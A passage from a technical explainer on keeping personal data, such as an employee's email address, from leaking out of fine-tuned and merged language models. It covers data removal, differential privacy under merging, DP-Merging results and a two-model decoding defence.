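Cleaning has its own weaknesses, such as the missed locations and stray placeholders that Furukawa and Oprea found. The surrounding text can also give away a removed detail. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) cites earlier work in which attackers reconstructed redacted items from their context with high accuracy. If the addresses of Ruth Calder's colleagues still show the company's usual pattern, anyone who knows her name can work out her address. The company would have to remove the pattern too, or accept that her address was always easy to guess.

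Later data can also undo the removal. Merging the cleaned model with the finance department's model, which was trained on the staff records, may make it able to reveal the address again. An assistant that needs the address for its work will have to look it up, so the company must rely on the model to disclose it only to the right people.

### Differential privacy

Sometimes the company wants the model to learn from its records as a whole but not from any one of them. Differential privacy puts a number on that aim. A training procedure $M$ has $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results:

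$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Let $D$ be a set of records that includes one email with Ruth Calder's address, and let $D'$ be the same records without that email. Let $S$ be the set of trained models that give out her address. Under the definition, the probability that training on $D$ produces a model in $S$ is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability for $D'$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. These probabilities come from randomness in training, which the method deliberately increases.

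At each step of gradient descent, the usual procedure first limits the length of every record's gradient to a constant $C$. If $C$ is 0.2, a record whose gradient has a length of 5 keeps a twenty-fifth of its influence. The procedure then adds random noise in proportion to $C$, so that nobody can tell from the result whether a particular record contributed. The noise mostly hides details that appear in only one record, while patterns that appear in thousands of records still stand out.

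The guarantee also covers everything that people do to the model later. Let $f$ be any later change that doesn't use the protected records, such as a merge with a public coding model. The changed model falls in $S$ exactly when the released model falls in the set of models that $f$ turns into members of $S$, written $f^{-1}(S)$. The definition already applies to that set:

$$\Pr[f(M(D))\in S]=\Pr[M(D)\in f^{-1}(S)]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[f(M(D'))\in S]+\delta$$

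If $f$ is random, as fine-tuning usually is, the same argument holds for each outcome of its randomness and therefore for their average. This is the post-processing property. It applies to any method of merging, fine-tuning, quantisation or pruning, including future ones, even if the people making the changes don't know the guarantee exists.

Merging with a model that learned the same records without protection violates the condition about the records. Choosing a merge weight by testing each candidate on the protected records also violates it, because the choice then depends on those records.

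The bound also lets fine-tuning raise the rate at which a model discloses data, as long as the rate stays within the limit. It doesn't stop a model from guessing common names either, as in Szep's experiments, where adding DPO afterwards didn't help under repeated sampling.

### How much a given epsilon permits

Ignoring $\delta$, an $\varepsilon$ of 8 means that training on the email could multiply the probability of an answer by up to $e^8$, or about 2,981. If a model trained without the email would give Ruth Calder's address once in a million answers, training on the email could raise that to 0.3%. If the address were easy enough to guess that the model would give it once in a hundred answers anyway, the limit would exceed 100% and have no effect. At an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the limits are 2.7 in a million and 2.7%.

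These are worst cases, and real leakage may be far lower. But an $\varepsilon$ of 8 doesn't prove that a company's model can't disclose an address.

*When Privacy Hurts Mergeability* sets $\delta$ to one divided by the number of training records. A procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would meet that standard even with $\varepsilon$ at zero, so a careful company would choose a much smaller $\delta$.

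A harder problem for Ruth Calder is that her address appears in more than one record. The definition covers a change to one record, so removing her completely takes $k$ changes, one for each record she is in. Applying the bound once for each change, with $\delta$ at zero, gives:

$$\Pr[M(D_0)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_1)\in S]\le\cdots\le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_k)\in S]$$

Her bound is therefore $k$ times $\varepsilon$. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and ten emails, the permitted ratio is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. To keep her total at 8, the company would need an $\varepsilon$ of 0.8 for each record. If her address were at the bottom of 1,000 emails, it would need an $\varepsilon$ of 0.008, and the noise required would probably prevent the model from learning much.

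The company could instead treat everything about one person as a single record and limit the length of its combined gradient. This gives that person the full guarantee but requires more noise relative to what the model learns. Many emails also concern several people, so someone has to decide whose record each one belongs to. Deleting the footers first would be simpler.

### When both models learned from the same records

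Merging a differentially private model with a public coding model leaves $\varepsilon$ unchanged. If the company instead merges two private models, one trained on its sales records and the other on its staff records, and no record is in both sets, the bound for each record is the larger of the two values of $\varepsilon$. If both models trained on the same records, the values can add up, so two models with an $\varepsilon$ of 4 may give a merged model with an $\varepsilon$ of 8. The values can also add up for a person who appears in both sets, even in different records.

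Yin, Zaheer and Li (2026) proved in *Differentially Private Model Merging* that averaging independently trained models reveals no more than publishing all of them. They also showed that this limit can't be tightened without knowing how the models were trained, because in the worst case the average reveals just as much.

Knowing the training procedure helps only in some cases. Yin and colleagues derive a tighter bound for models trained independently with full batches, which means that every step uses the whole dataset. They express it in Rényi differential privacy, a related measure whose costs add up conveniently over training steps. For models with identical settings and merge weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1, their formula reduces to:

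$$\text{cost of the merged model}\le\frac{\text{cost of one model}}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Merging two models with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives a privacy loss of at most 1.47 times that of a single model. With equal weights, the loss is twice a single model's, the same as for publishing both models. The loss rises because averaging cancels some of each model's random noise but keeps whatever both models learned from Ruth Calder's record. Zaman's group saw something similar in ordinary merges, where text that every model had memorised survived almost intact.

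Yin and colleagues also analyse a simpler alternative, picking one of the models at random and releasing only that one. The privacy loss is then no greater than that of the least private model. Their experiments used small image classifiers and measured accuracy against the calculated privacy loss, so they don't show how much personal text a merged language model would reveal.

### Why private models merge badly

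The guarantee survives a merge better than the model's usefulness does. *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability* explains this with an approximation for how much a model's loss on its own task rises when merging moves its weights from $w_t$ to $w_{\text{merge}}$:

$$\text{rise in loss}\approx\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}(H_t)\,\lVert w_{\text{merge}}-w_t\rVert^2$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}(H_t)$ is the largest curvature of the loss around the trained model. The noise and the limits on gradients tend to leave each model where the loss curves more sharply, so a small change to its weights does more harm. They also push the models farther from their shared pre-trained model, so merging has to move them farther.

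The paper's remedy, DP-Merging, changes the private training but not the merging method. At each step, it moves to a nearby point where the loss is higher and calculates the update there, which favours regions where the loss is flatter. It also pulls the weights gently back towards the pre-trained model. This pull doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee because it doesn't use the records. But the move to a higher-loss point means each step needs two noisy gradients instead of one, and the privacy calculation has to count both.

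The table gives average accuracy on eight image tasks and average scores on eight language tasks, after merging the models for each set with TIES. Each cell compares ordinary differentially private training with the improved version.

| $\varepsilon$ | Permitted ratio, $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Image tasks | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 46.1 → 52.2 | 64.6 → 68.4 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 52.8 → 58.6 | 68.3 → 70.6 |
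| 4 | 55 | 57.5 → 62.1 | 74.3 → 76.5 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 62.0 → 66.7 | 76.3 → 77.8 |

At an $\varepsilon$ of 4, the separate models averaged 79.7% on the image tasks and 80.6 on the language tasks, so merging lowered performance a great deal even with the improved training. These scores don't show how much of the loss was due to differential privacy, because merging eight specialists usually loses some accuracy and the paper gives no scores for merges of models trained without privacy. Its measurements of curvature and distance, which both grew as the privacy setting became stricter, are better evidence for its explanation.

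The language models were versions of RoBERTa, which classify text rather than generate it, and nobody tried to extract personal data from them. For the company, the results mean that a private model might lose much of what it learned from the records when another team merges it, even though its privacy guarantee still holds.

### Protecting the answers instead of the weights

A method that Segal and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 offers a different guarantee. They split the training data into two parts and fine-tune a separate model on each. To choose each token of an answer, they compare the two models' probabilities and favour tokens that are likely under both. If Ruth Calder's emails are all in one part, only the model trained on that part can have memorised her address, and the other model's low probability for the address keeps it out of the answer.

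Suppose the next character of her address is a digit. The model that saw her emails gives the right digit a probability of 91% and every other digit 1%. The other model gives each of the ten digits 10%. An older method takes the lower of the two probabilities for each digit and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The right digit still gets 53%, because the first model gave every other digit only 1%.

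The new method first divides each model's probabilities by their geometric mean. This scores each digit relative to the model's usual level, so one very confident prediction no longer lowers the scores of the rest. Taking the lower score for each digit and rescaling now gives the right digit a probability of 15%.

The method also uses the original model from before fine-tuning. For each of the two fine-tuned models, it keeps the relative probabilities of the ten tokens with the most important changes and resets the rest to the original model's values. This removes most of what an attacker could learn from small shifts in rare tokens but keeps the changes that affect ordinary answers.

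Let $r$ be the probability that the combined system gives a token and $q$ the probability from the model that never saw the address. The theorem states:

$$\frac{r(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\le\frac{t_r}{t_q}\,e^{k_x}$$

In tests on mathematical abstracts, $k_x$ was at most 0.004 for 99% of prompts, so the last factor was almost exactly 1. Segal and colleagues expect the other factor, the ratio of the two geometric means, to be small for most prompts, but the theorem doesn't set a fixed limit on it.

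They tested the method on seven-billion-parameter models trained for 50 passes through the data to encourage memorisation. One dataset contained invented names with ten-digit identity numbers. An ordinary fine-tuned model gave the complete number for 73% of the names, the older method for 15%, and the new one for fewer than 0.1%. Accuracy at predicting the next token of unseen text didn't fall.

Some leakage remained in longer text. Given the true beginning of a mathematical abstract from the training data, the ordinary model predicted the next token correctly 84% of the time and the protected system 46%. The ordinary model's accuracy was 38% on abstracts that were not in its training data.

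The guarantee depends on each secret appearing in no more than one of the two parts. An address at the foot of every email would appear in both unless the company kept each person's emails together in one part. Segal and colleagues cite earlier work in which related methods kept much of their protection with up to a third of the data in both parts, but their own theorem doesn't cover that case.

A more basic limit is that the protection comes from how the system combines three models as it answers. Anyone who downloads the models can run only the one that memorised the address. The method therefore suits a company that keeps its models on its own servers and just lets people ask them questions, but it doesn't protect a model that the company releases for others to merge.

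The table compares the methods by what each one promises, what it costs and what researchers have measured.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging back (Farn and colleagues) | None | Some of the new skill | Harmful requests after fine-tuning on four kinds of task |
| SafeMERGE | None | Safety examples and an unaligned version of the model | Harmful requests on four models |
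| AlignMerge | None, only a penalty for losing alignment | Data to find the directions that matter | Toxicity and general alignment in five model families |
| Repeating DPO or KTO | None | Suitable privacy pairs and a new run after every change | No direct test; mixing in safety examples usually reduced unsafe replies |
| TAR | None | Simulated attacks throughout training | Hazardous knowledge under 24 to 26 kinds of fine-tuning |
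| Removing the data | No memory of what the company removed, unless later data supplies it | Missed items, and placeholders in replies | Quality of cleaning and of replies |
| Differential privacy | A limit for each record that survives any change made without the records | Lower accuracy, especially after merging | Extraction before any later change; accuracy after merging |
| Two models combined (Segal and colleagues) | A conditional limit on the system's answers, not on its weights | Three models running at once, and carefully separated data | Extraction of identity numbers, planted secrets and training text |
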